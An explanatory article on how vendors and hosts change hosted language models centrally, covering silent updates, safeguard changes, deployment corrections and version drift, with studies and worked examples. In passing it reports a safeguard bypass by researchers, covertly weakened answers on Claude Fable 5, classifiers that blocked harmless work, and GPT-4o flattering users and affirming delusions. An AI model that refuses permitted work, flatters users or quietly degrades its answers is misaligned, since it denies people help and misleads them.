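# Updating deployed AI through the cloud: what central control of a model's behaviour gives and what it takes away

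## What does it mean to update an AI product without changing the user's software?

Many products built on a large language model run the model in a data centre, not on the user's device. The app or web page sends what a person types to the data centre and displays the text that comes back. The company that controls the model can change it there, and the product can then behave differently for every customer from the next request on, without any change to the software on their devices.

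A model supplied in this way is a *hosted model*. Other programs reach it through an API (application programming interface), an agreed format for sending requests and receiving answers over a network. Up to four parties are involved. The *vendor*, such as Anthropic with its Claude models or OpenAI with its GPT models, controls the model and can change its behaviour remotely. A *host* is a cloud service, such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft's Azure, that serves models, often another company's, under its own settings and timetable. A *product maker* builds the vendor's model into its own product, and the *user* is the person or organisation that uses that product. One company can fill several of these roles. For example, OpenAI is both the vendor and the product maker when someone uses ChatGPT on its website.

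### Who holds the copy

The publisher of an installed word processor can write a new version at any time, but that version has no effect until it reaches the user's machine. The user can usually postpone the update, try it on one computer first, or keep the old installer. Automatic updating weakens that choice, but it still leaves a file with a version number on the user's own disk.

Security software is an older and closer example. An antivirus program has an engine, which seldom changes, and a set of detection rules, which its maker may revise several times a day and the program downloads automatically. New rules can make the program quarantine an attachment that it let the user open yesterday, even though the rest of the program is the same. Software makers have therefore been changing how their products behave remotely for decades. But antivirus rules are sent to the customer's machine,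 where an administrator can check which set is in force and, in many business products, delay a new one. The changing parts of a hosted model stay on the provider's servers, where the customer can't inspect them.

Customers can also run a model themselves. A model's *weights* are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns input into output. Some developers publish the weights, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines. The customer then decides when to change that copy, and the developer can't alter it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of what companies disclose about changes after release, excludes published weights that come without a hosted API, because the changes it covers happen only in hosted deployment.

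Published weights do not help much, however, if somebody else runs them. The hosts Together AI and Groq both serve gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI has published. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Together AI states the numerical precision at which it runs the weights and Groq does not. Lowering the precision (*quantization*) saves memory and money but can change the answers. A Groq customer can therefore download the same weights and still not know exactly what is answering its requests.

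### One request, there and back

Suppose a company called Tillhelp sells a customer-service assistant to online shops. A clerk at one shop pastes in a complaint from a buyer who received a kettle with a cracked lid, scalded a hand, and wants a refund. The clerk clicks "draft reply". After the browser sends the complaint to Tillhelp's server, nothing on the clerk's computer affects what the reply will say.

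Tillhelp's server now assembles the request that the model will receive. It precedes the complaint with a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions such as "be courteous, never promise a refund the policy does not allow". It also searches the shop's documents for relevant passages, here the refund policy, and pastes them in, which is called *retrieval*. Tillhelp can reword the prompt or index different documents in minutes, without retraining anything, and the clerk will not know unless Tillhelp announces the change. Where the vendor runs the chatbot itself, the vendor writes the system prompt, and small edits to it can have large effects. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) counts three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates changed the live system prompt of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X.

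The request must also name a model. The name may be a *snapshot*, an identifier meant to denote one fixed version, or an *alias*, a stable name that the vendor can point at successive snapshots. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records updates on 24 June and 6 August to the alias chat-latest, which follows the model then in use in ChatGPT. If Tillhelp had written that alias into its code, the clerk would have had a new model on both dates without any edit by Tillhelp. OpenAI recommends a different model for production use. A product maker can learn the date of an update by reading the changelog, but the clerk has no reason to read it.

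If Tillhelp buys the model through a host, its requests also pass through systems that the vendor does not run. For example, Microsoft adds content-filtering models, blocklists and prompt transformation by default to nearly all the OpenAI models it serves on Azure. OpenAI's own API does not have that default filter, so the same model can behave differently on the two services.

In *Updates to content filtering*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Donoher (2025) described a product that used GPT-4 on Azure to turn incident reports into structured data. The content filter blocked one prompt about 60% of the time for suspected self-harm, probably because the reports described injuries. Some weeks later, the same prompt went through every time with the same model and filter settings. Donoher asked for a history of changes to the filter. A volunteer moderator replied that no public changelog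 exists and that Microsoft can tune the classifiers without a new API version. This is one developer's account, and nobody in the exchange established that the filter had changed. Either way, Donoher's team had begun rewriting the prompt and looking at other models to fix a problem that then disappeared, and had no way of knowing whether it would return.

Hosts can also shield their customers from change. Microsoft lets a customer stay on a particular model version or move automatically to new ones as they appear. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, Amazon deploys each vendor's models in separate accounts that the vendors cannot access, so a vendor that changes its own servers has not yet changed the copy on Bedrock. The two can differ for months. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, and Abraham and Bucknall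 found that AWS still listed the model until 10 September, 143 days later.

If Tillhelp buys directly from the vendor, a *safety classifier* usually checks the request before the main model starts to answer. The classifier is a separate model that screens requests or answers, and the vendor can update it independently. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for its Claude Fable 5 models, records an update to the biology classifier on 6 August 2026 that left the models' names unchanged. The update took effect on Anthropic's own apps and platform, with Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Foundry among the services "to follow". Anthropic's checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a passage that Tillhelp retrieved could trigger one even if the clerk's own text was harmless.

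A journalist encountered such a classifier in the week Fable 5 came out. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model that Wednesday but got a normal answer by the time the article appeared. The article does not establish what changed in between.

A *router* then selects which machine, and sometimes which model, will handle the request. InfoQ (2025), a software news site, reported that Anthropic served Claude on three hardware platforms, and that bugs in routing and in the software that compiles the model for its chips had degraded answers that summer. Even without a bug, a change of chip or compiler can alter the text. Different hardware rounds and orders its arithmetic differently, which slightly shifts the model's probabilities for the next word. The model usually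 chooses the same word anyway, but when two candidates are almost tied, the shift can change which one it chooses, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that word. Chauvin and colleagues use this sensitivity to near-ties to detect changes from outside.

Two entries from OpenAI show how ordinary such work is. On 3 February 2026 the company announced that it had made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by improving the software that serves it, without changing the weights. On 13 March it fixed a small bug in GPT-5.4's image encoder and told customers they didn't need to do anything. If the clerk had attached a photo of the kettle lid, the assistant might have read it better on the 14th than on the 12th, without any decision by Tillhelp or the shop.

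The weights may well be the steadiest part of the chain. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind an existing model identifier; an improved model gets a new one. It also warns that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the procedure that picks each word from the model's probabilities) can change around those weights, occasionally producing minor differences in behaviour. So even if a vendor keeps its promise about the weights, how far a snapshot keeps behaviour constant in practice is an open question.

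According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, if a classifier declines a request, Tillhelp's server receives an ordinary successful response marked as a refusal, normally with a category such as "bio" or "cyber". Tillhelp can ask Anthropic's servers to retry declined requests on another model. If it leaves the choice of that model to Anthropic, Anthropic can change the choice without any edit to Tillhelp's code. Anthropic's model listing doesn't show which substitute it uses for each model, but every response names the model that wrote it. After a switch, later requests in the same conversation may go straight to the substitute for about an hour.

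So Tillhelp has a record of which model drafted the reply about the kettle, but the clerk sees only the text. Anthropic's own apps show users a notice when the model has switched, while Tillhelp's product shows one only if Tillhelp built it.

The labels appear only if the vendor chooses to send them. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it applied a further safeguard to requests for help with developing frontier language models, and sent no label. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the methods from the system card, the safety document published with the model: modifying the prompt, *steering vectors* (adjustments to the model's internal activity while it runs) and light fine-tuning, which trains a small number of parameters. The model would still answer, but less well. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers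 and developers objected strongly. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company apologised within about a day and said it would make the safeguard visible.

### Three layers, and when a change is silent

Abraham and Bucknall sort changes after release into three layers:

| Layer | What can change |
|---|---|
| Model | The weights, through further training, distillation (training a model to imitate another) or quantization |
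| System | System prompts, classifiers, retrieval, access to tools, routing, the computing budget for each answer, and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units a model reads |
| Surface | Differences between a vendor's chatbot and its API, and replacement of the model in the middle of a session |

The division is useful mainly because it separates the weights, the focus of current AI rules, from everything else that shaped the reply about the kettle. It omits chips and compilers, although they can change the output. Its surface layer is more a list of places where a user may notice that the parts differ than a set of parts. Different companies can also control parts of the same layer. Tillhelp's system prompt, Azure's filter and Anthropic's classifier all belong to the system layer, and three separate companies can change them without consulting one another.

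Abraham and Bucknall define a *silent update* as a change to a deployed system that materially affects what users experience and has no corresponding public disclosure. When they score companies, they use a stricter definition, which requires the disclosure to link the change to a specific named version and an effective date. The stricter definition is more practical, because a general notice that "we regularly improve our filters" would not help Donoher match a change to a fault.

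By that standard OpenAI's image fix was not silent, because the changelog gives both the model and the day. If Microsoft did alter its filter in the summer of 2025, that was a silent update, at least on the moderator's account. Anthropic's biology classifier is a partial case. The help page dates the change on Anthropic's own services, but it gives no version for the classifier and no date for the change at the hosts. The hidden safeguard in Fable 5 does not fit the definition, because it came with a newly named model and Anthropic disclosed it in the system card on the day of release. Yet a person who received a weakened answer could not have known that it was weakened. A product maker needs changes to be both disclosed publicly and visible in the individual answers they affect.

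Outsiders usually cannot tell which layer has changed. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same political questions to chatbots every day for about a month, and also asked the Claude models each day for their knowledge cutoff. Claude Sonnet 5 usually answered January 2026. On six days in September it answered the end of August, and on those days its comments averaged 82.5 characters instead of 71.0 and its ratings of proposed reforms shifted. The study acknowledges that a model's statement about its own training is weak evidence, but the change in length was far larger than chance would explain. It concludes that a different model or configuration was probably running under the same name. New weights, misrouted requests or an altered prompt could each have produced that pattern.

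## What does central updating let a vendor do?

Central control lets a vendor fix a fault for every customer without asking any of them to act. Suppose the model behind Tillhelp's assistant starts misreading dates and drafts replies saying a return deadline has passed when it hasn't. Once the vendor corrects the fault on its own servers, the next draft is right in Tillhelp's product and in every other product that calls the model.

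### How much a fast fix saves

If customers send a model 100 million requests a day and a fault spoils 1 answer in 10,000, they receive 10,000 bad answers a day. If the vendor fixes the fault centrally one day after discovering it, customers receive another 10,000 bad answers before the fix.

Suppose the same model ran as installed software, and each week half of the users who still lacked the patch installed it. After *t* days, the share of users without it would be 2^(−*t*/7). Integrating that share over time gives the average time a user goes without the patch, which is 7/ln 2, or about 10.1 days. At 10,000 bad answers a day, that makes about 101,000 bad answers in total.

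The comparison assumes that all users send requests at the same rate, that the fault affects them equally, and that the central fix works at once and breaks nothing else. It also assumes that the installed patch is ready when the fault is discovered, which favours installed software. If writing that patch also takes a day, the total rises to about 111,000. The comparison also assumes that everyone eventually installs the patch. If 5% of users never did, they would together keep getting 500 bad answers a day.

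The tenfold gap depends heavily on how slowly people install patches. If automatic updates reach half of the remaining machines each day, the total for installed copies falls to about 14,000 bad answers. Neither method helps until somebody notices the fault. If that took 30 days, customers would already have received 300,000 bad answers, and the totals would be 310,000 with central updating and 401,000 with installed patches. A vendor that monitors its model poorly therefore loses most of the advantage of central updating.

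The quickest correction is often a *rollback*, which returns all traffic to an earlier version. The vendor can do this before it understands the fault. In 2025, OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter its users.

### From a rate limit to a shutdown

A vendor can also restrict a model while it works on a repair. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a range of such responses for risks that emerge only after release, either because testing missed them or because users found ways to get more capability from the model.

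| Response | What the vendor can do |
|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block particular people or groups, or keep access only for an approved list |
| Limit frequency | Cap the prompts per hour, the number of users or the number of applications |
| Restrict capabilities | Filter the answers, shorten the text the model can take in at once, withdraw fine-tuning, or retrain the model to avoid a task |
| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or cut off tools such as web browsing |
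| Shut down | Withdraw the model, power off its machines or delete it |

The vendor can combine these measures, which gives it options between doing nothing and switching everything off. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company raises its hourly prompt limit, which makes autonomous agents practical for the first time, and some people use them to destabilise a small country's government. The company then restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers with safety-critical work, such as emergency services.

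Shutdown is the response most likely to break other companies' products, so O'Brien and colleagues want vendors and product makers to agree in advance to fall back on an older model, ordinary software or human staff. They also want contracts to permit these corrections and exempt them from any uptime guarantee, so that a vendor is not under pressure to restore a dangerous model.

Vendors may not always act, because withdrawing a model costs revenue and may send customers to a less careful competitor. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but few products depended on either by then. A model that thousands of products have used for a year would be much harder to withdraw.

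Companies have since adopted parts of this approach. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation group METR, lists safeguards on deployed models and conditions for halting deployment among the elements in the policies of companies including Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. There was also an actual withdrawal in 2026, which is stronger evidence than a written condition.

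### Safeguards changed after launch

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals' access to the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everybody. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time. Willison (2026), who had a script calling the model about once a minute, lost API access at 9:59 pm. He received an error message with an instruction to use Claude Opus 4.8, an older model.

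A vendor can withdraw a model worldwide in an evening, but it can restrict access selectively only if it knows who its users are. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a vendor can identify its paying customers more easily than it can identify the people who use those customers' products.

The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new safety classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and restored the model on 1 July. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which affected many customers who had never tried the technique.

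It is doubtful that the change prevented much harm. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and it thought the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. The case is better evidence that a vendor can act quickly, although the repair took far longer than the withdrawal. The model was unavailable for 19 days, and Anthropic spent some of that time reviewing the evidence with the government.

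Vendors can loosen a safeguard in the same way. Fable 5 launched with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions, because Anthropic judged that the model could significantly help someone trying to build a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company later narrowed the classifier. Its staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should stop, consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training examples from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still stopped harmful requests. In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model. Questions about symptoms or lab results now usually reach Fable 5, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still do not.

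One benefit of central updating is that a vendor can release a model earlier, with a safeguard set too strictly, and revise the safeguard later. Anthropic argues that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months until it had a more precise filter. But vendors can also use this reasoning to excuse releasing a model with a safeguard set too loosely. O'Brien and colleagues warn that competition may push companies to play down risks before release and rely too much on corrections afterwards. Some harms can't be corrected by then, because closing a user's account does not retrieve dangerous information the user has already passed on.

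The best-documented improvement of this kind concerns people in distress. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 while still working on how the model responded to them. The company wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses, had clinicians review them and trained the model further. *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) gives 3 October as the date of the resulting update to ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI had also begun testing a router in September. The router can move a single sensitive message to a different model, according to a statement by the head of ChatGPT reproduced in Willison (2025).

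OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that responses that fell short of its guidelines became 65% less common in conversations about self-harm or severe mental illness, and about 80% less common where users showed emotional reliance on the chatbot. In an automated evaluation on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the new model's responses were 92% compliant, compared with 27% for the previous GPT-5.

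OpenAI wrote the guides, trained the model on them and estimated the result, which is reason for some caution about the exact percentages. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Still, the clinicians' ratings and the automated tests both show an improvement.

OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. Few of them would look for a patch, so for users like these, a correction that needs no action from them is worth more than a calculation based on average delays suggests.

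OpenAI changed the same safeguards again in 2026, this time by giving the model short summaries of safety-relevant context. OpenAI reports that on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% where a user might harm others. In ordinary conversations, users showed no meaningful preference between answers with and without the added context.

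### Improvements that arrive without any work

Most updates are routine. When OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default in May 2026, it said the model produced 52.5% fewer false claims than its predecessor on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance. Paying users could keep the old model for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Products that call an alias can also receive such improvements.

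The broadest count of such updates is now mostly of historical interest. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, analysed 143 changelog entries that Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI published between October 2023 and January 2025. It sorted the entries into eight types and compared each type with the sources of systemic risk in the EU's AI Act and the accompanying code of practice. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* reports that the updated models scored higher on standard tests than they had at first release, with accuracy up by an average of 10.2% on graduate-level questions and 32.3% on mathematical reasoning.

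The analysts judged that 61.1% of the updates could raise systemic risk, while only 4.8% focused on safety and security. The 61.1% covers changes that add features, extend capabilities or bring a model to more people, such as the launch of the Gemini app on iPhones. These updates could increase risk without having caused any harm. The analysts must also have used a base other than the 143 entries for this figure, because no whole number of entries out of 143 gives 61.1%.

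The sample also omits silent updates, because changelogs contain only what companies chose to announce. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so some entries probably record new files for customers to download rather than remote changes. Still, the study shows that in those 16 months vendors announced far more updates that extended their models than updates that made them safer.

### Copies that nobody can recall

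Everything so far depends on the vendor controlling the running copies. O'Brien and colleagues exclude openly released models from their proposals because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that sites such as Hugging Face can take down a model, which deters casual users, but anyone who has kept the files can still run them or post them elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make people adopt it.

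For an ordinary fault, that resembles the slow patching in the example above. Misuse is worse, because the example assumed that everyone wanted the patch. Someone who uses a model to do harm has good reason to keep the old copy, and can also remove the new one's safeguards by further training.

Some central control remains when customers use a model with published weights through a hosting company instead of running it themselves. A host such as Together AI or Groq can replace or withdraw the copy it serves. O'Brien and colleagues note that most large-scale use of AI runs on cloud companies' machines, and suggest that those companies could help to shut down a dangerous model, whoever developed it. They could not shut down a copy running on somebody's own hardware.

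People who run the weights themselves can, according to Bengio and colleagues, keep sensitive data on their own machines, adapt the model to a minority language or to legal drafting, and search it for flaws. A copy that stays fixed is especially useful to researchers, who can rerun an experiment on exactly the same model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that the extra information vendors provide about closed models does not generally make up for the missing weights. With the weights, the tokenizer and working code, a researcher can see the probability the model assigns to every possible next word, not only the text it produces.

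A customer that runs its own copy of an open-weight model doesn't receive improvements automatically. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones in early 2026, so the customer may start with a weaker model and must then replace it themselves. A suitable replacement may not be available. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) points out that a developer can stop publishing weights or attach stricter terms to the next release. The customer can keep training the version it holds, but can't rebuild the model with a different mix of data unless the developer has also released the training materials.

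## How can an improved model break a product built on it?

A customer of a hosted model gets the vendor's improvements automatically, including those that don't suit the customer's product. Vendors usually judge a new version by its average score over many tasks. A product maker needs the model to keep doing a few specific tasks, often in a specific way, and a version with a better average can do those tasks worse. *Version drift* is change over time in the output a product gets from a model whose name stays the same.

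Suppose the old version behind Tillhelp's assistant wrote long replies, so Tillhelp's developers added "be very brief" to the system prompt. A new version that is already concise may follow that instruction so closely that it leaves out the return address. Tillhelp's server also reads the refund amount from each draft with a *parser*, code that picks data out of text with a fixed layout. If the new version puts a friendly sentence before the data, the parser can fail even though the amount is right. Shop staff may also rely on something nobody promised them, such as every draft ending with the order number, which they copy into another system.

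Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, point out that vendors give product makers no specification of a model's behaviour to test against. Tillhelp therefore can't show that the missing order number is a fault. In a small manual test with 25 coding prompts, the researchers found that Claude versions stayed reliable at database and login code but varied more in structured output. Opus 4.5, for example, wrapped its data in an extra layer of metadata. The researchers ran each prompt only three to five times, through Anthropic's chat website, so the test provides examples of what can go wrong but little evidence of how often it does.

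Drift can also appear in behaviour the vendor didn't mean to change, because the same weights produce all of a model's behaviour. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small open models on subtly harmful medical advice. The models became more willing to comply with harmful requests on other subjects, and this shift would not have shown up in a single score averaged over all the tests. Kaplan chose bad training data on purpose, so the experiment shows that such side effects are possible but doesn't show that ordinary updates often cause them.

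### One thousand cases

Suppose a vendor tests two versions on the same 1,000 cases. The old version gets 900 right and the new one 920.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The 40 cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong are *negative flips*. Researchers calculate the *negative flip rate* in two ways. *MUSCLE*, a paper from Apple (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), divides the number of flips by all cases, which gives 40/1,000, or 4%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides it by the cases the old version got right, which gives 40/900, or 4.4%. The second figure is more useful to a product maker because it estimates the chance that something that works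 today will stop working.

The *drift statistic* is the probability that two versions give different outcomes on the same request:

D = P(old outcome ≠ new outcome)

If an outcome is just "right" or "wrong", drift is (40 + 60)/1,000, or 10%. Drift is the sum of the two kinds of flip, while the gain in accuracy is the difference between them, 6% − 4% = 2%. If an outcome is the answer itself, drift could be as high as 14%, because the two versions may have given different wrong answers in the 40 cases that both got wrong. Answers can be compared directly without knowing which one is right.

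We can learn very little about flips from the two accuracy figures, because scores of 900 and 920 are compatible with anything from 0 to 80 negative flips.

The vendor announces that accuracy has risen from 90% to 92%. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 cases resemble Tillhelp's requests, and that the old version got 48 of them right. If 30 of the 40 negative flips are among those 50 cases, but only one of the 60 new successes is, the new version gets 19 right. Tillhelp's accuracy drops from 96% to 38%. Accuracy on the other 950 cases rises from 89.7% to 94.8%, so most customers benefit from the update.

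A product maker can lose money on an update even if its requests match the vendor's test exactly, because some errors cost more than others. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes multiplying the probability of each kind of failure by the damage it does, when that damage can be priced. If a wrong refund costs a shop £20 and a newly correct draft saves £1 of a clerk's time, the 40 negative flips cost £800 and the 60 new successes save £60.

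Some flips happen by chance, because models often vary their answers from run to run. If a version gets a case right 95% of the time, two tests of it with no update between them would show a negative flip (right the first time, wrong the second) in 0.95 × 0.05, or about 5%, of such pairs. Anyone measuring drift therefore needs to know how often the same version's answers change between runs.

### ChatGPT in the spring of 2023

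The best-known study of version drift is now mainly of historical interest. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. The revised paper covers eight tasks, with these results for GPT-4:

| Task | Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | Correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
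| Counting "happy numbers", defined by a sum over their digits | Correct | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions | Answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion survey | Answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Questions needing several Wikipedia searches | Exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Writing code | Ran as delivered and passed the tests | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| US medical licensing questions | Correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |
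| Visual puzzles | Exact match | | up about 2 points |

GPT-3.5 often moved the other way. Its accuracy on prime numbers rose from 49.6% to 76.2%, for example.

The coding result shows most clearly how an improvement can break a product. Out of 50 problems, the number for which the model's program ran as delivered fell from 26 to 5. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which look tidy in a chat window but stop the program from running. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 35 of the programs passed. A product that already stripped such text would have gained 9 working programs from the update, while one that ran the answer directly would have lost 21.

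On the medical questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only about 4 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. The negative flip rate must therefore have been between 4.2% and 8.2% of all questions, depending on how many changes were corrections or swaps between wrong answers. Some answers also change by chance. In the same study, repeat runs of the same version of GPT-3.5 disagreed on 2.8% of survey opinions for March and 7.0% for June, while 27% changed between the two versions.

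Many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that it had measured a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. A model can have an ability and not use it in response to a particular prompt. They also criticised the study's first version for testing only prime numbers. They tried 500 composite numbers and concluded that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". Each version's score therefore depended on whether the test used prime or composite numbers.

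The revised paper uses 500 primes and 500 composites, and the March version still scores 84%. The choice of composites probably explains much of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from a range in which more than half of the composites are even and therefore easy to recognise. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes, with no factor below 30. The March version could apparently recognise easy composites but could not properly test hard numbers. The June version mostly did not follow the instruction to reason step by step, and its answers averaged 3.9 characters, compared with 638.3 in March.

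Narayanan and Kapoor were right that none of this shows a loss of capability. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very hard to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse. But Narayanan and Kapoor also note that code a product maker has already shipped to customers may break when the underlying model behaves differently, even if a new prompt would bring the old ability back.

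### Prompts that stop fitting

Whether an update helps can depend on the prompt. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) tested five OpenAI models on classifying online comments as toxic or not, using four prompts and two datasets, and treated each pair of models as a possible update. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations of update, prompt and dataset, usually by more than 5 percentage points.

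Anyone who used the alias gpt-3.5-turbo received one of those updates automatically. After it, accuracy on general web comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the simplest prompt, but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with a prompt that included two worked examples. Two products using the model for this same task would have become more or less accurate depending on which prompt they used.

Across all the updates, 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong. On discussions from the software site GitHub, 90% of these regressions involved toxic posts, the kind a moderation product is meant to catch, although such posts made up only 42.5% of the data. Rechecking only the cases where the model seemed unsure would not have been enough, because 63.8% of the regressions occurred where the model had given the same answer in all 20 repeat runs.

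The models in that study are long out of date, but the problem persists. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) tested two fixed prompts on successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama. The models graded how well a passage answered a search query, and the researchers compared these grades with human ones. One prompt called for a direct grade, while the other broke the query into questions and checked whether the passage answered each.

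When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini, exact agreement with the human graders fell from 55.8% to 35.6% under the direct prompt and rose from 39.0% to 45.1% under the question-based prompt. The question-based prompt now worked better, but even a team that switched to it would have ended up below its original 55.8%. Moving from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 improved overall agreement, but 5.7% of cases went from right to wrong under the direct prompt. These shifts are unlikely to be due to chance, because overall agreement barely changed when the researchers repeated the test three times on each Gemini Flash model.

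Even when a new model scores higher on average, the questions it newly gets wrong can be surprising. In one of Sheng and Lu's examples, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, but its successor, Qwen3, chose the howler monkey. In another, the models had to work out a teacher's weekly income from five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students in each class paying $15. The old model correctly answered $7,425, but the new one answered $2,925, which counts the classes from only one weekday and Saturday.

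Some flips inside a product never reach its user. *RAGFlip* (2026) examines upgrades to the search component that finds documents for a model to read. When a newer search method missed evidence that the old one had found, the final answer changed from right to wrong in only 15% to 21% of cases. In most of the others, the model had already answered wrongly with the better evidence. So Tillhelp should count flips in its finished drafts as well as in the model and the search index.

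### One name, tested twice

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent example of a model's behaviour changing while its name stayed the same. The study tested how ChatGPT models respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another model played the user in 20-turn conversations, starting from 14 prompts about subjects such as vaccine conspiracies and delusions of grandeur. Graders scored harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

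The researchers tested gpt-5-chat-latest through the API in early October 2025 and compared the results with a mid-August run by SpiralBench, the benchmark they had based their method on. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour, and by October the ratio had roughly reversed. The same grading model scored both runs. GPT-4o's results stayed roughly the same between the two dates, which makes it less likely that a difference in the test setup caused the reversal.

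The comparison uses only 14 prompts, and its August run was not part of Kirgis and colleagues' own experiment. But the dates fit OpenAI's 3 October safety update to ChatGPT's default model, which this alias was meant to follow. If that update caused the drift, the drift was a large improvement, but it could still have caused problems for a product. If a company had written firm instructions in August to stop the model flattering people and was still using them in October, the model would no longer have needed them and might have become too harsh with customers.

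Even on a single date, the model's name was an unreliable guide to its behaviour. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the ChatGPT website, although OpenAI offered that API model for evaluating how the website's model behaved.

### A yardstick that changes length

Drift causes a different problem when customers use a hosted model to measure something. Perspective API, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores how toxic a text is on a scale from 0 to 1. News sites have used it to moderate comments, and researchers have used it to compare the toxicity of language models. Jigsaw retrained it from time to time because insults and slurs change.

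In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used Perspective to rescore a standard set of about 99,000 text fragments in February 2023. Perspective had first scored them by 2020. The number above the usual toxicity threshold of 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 fragments had moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way, so roughly 10% of the set had changed label. A website that hid comments scoring above 0.5 could have started showing nearly half of what it used to hide, without changing its settings.

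They also rescored the saved outputs of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark less than six months old. The scores of 13 models changed on the main toxicity measure. This produced 24 changes in the ranking, because a model's rank can change when other models' scores do. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place with the same text. Anyone who compared a new score with an old published one might have credited a new method with reducing toxicity when only the scoring tool had changed.

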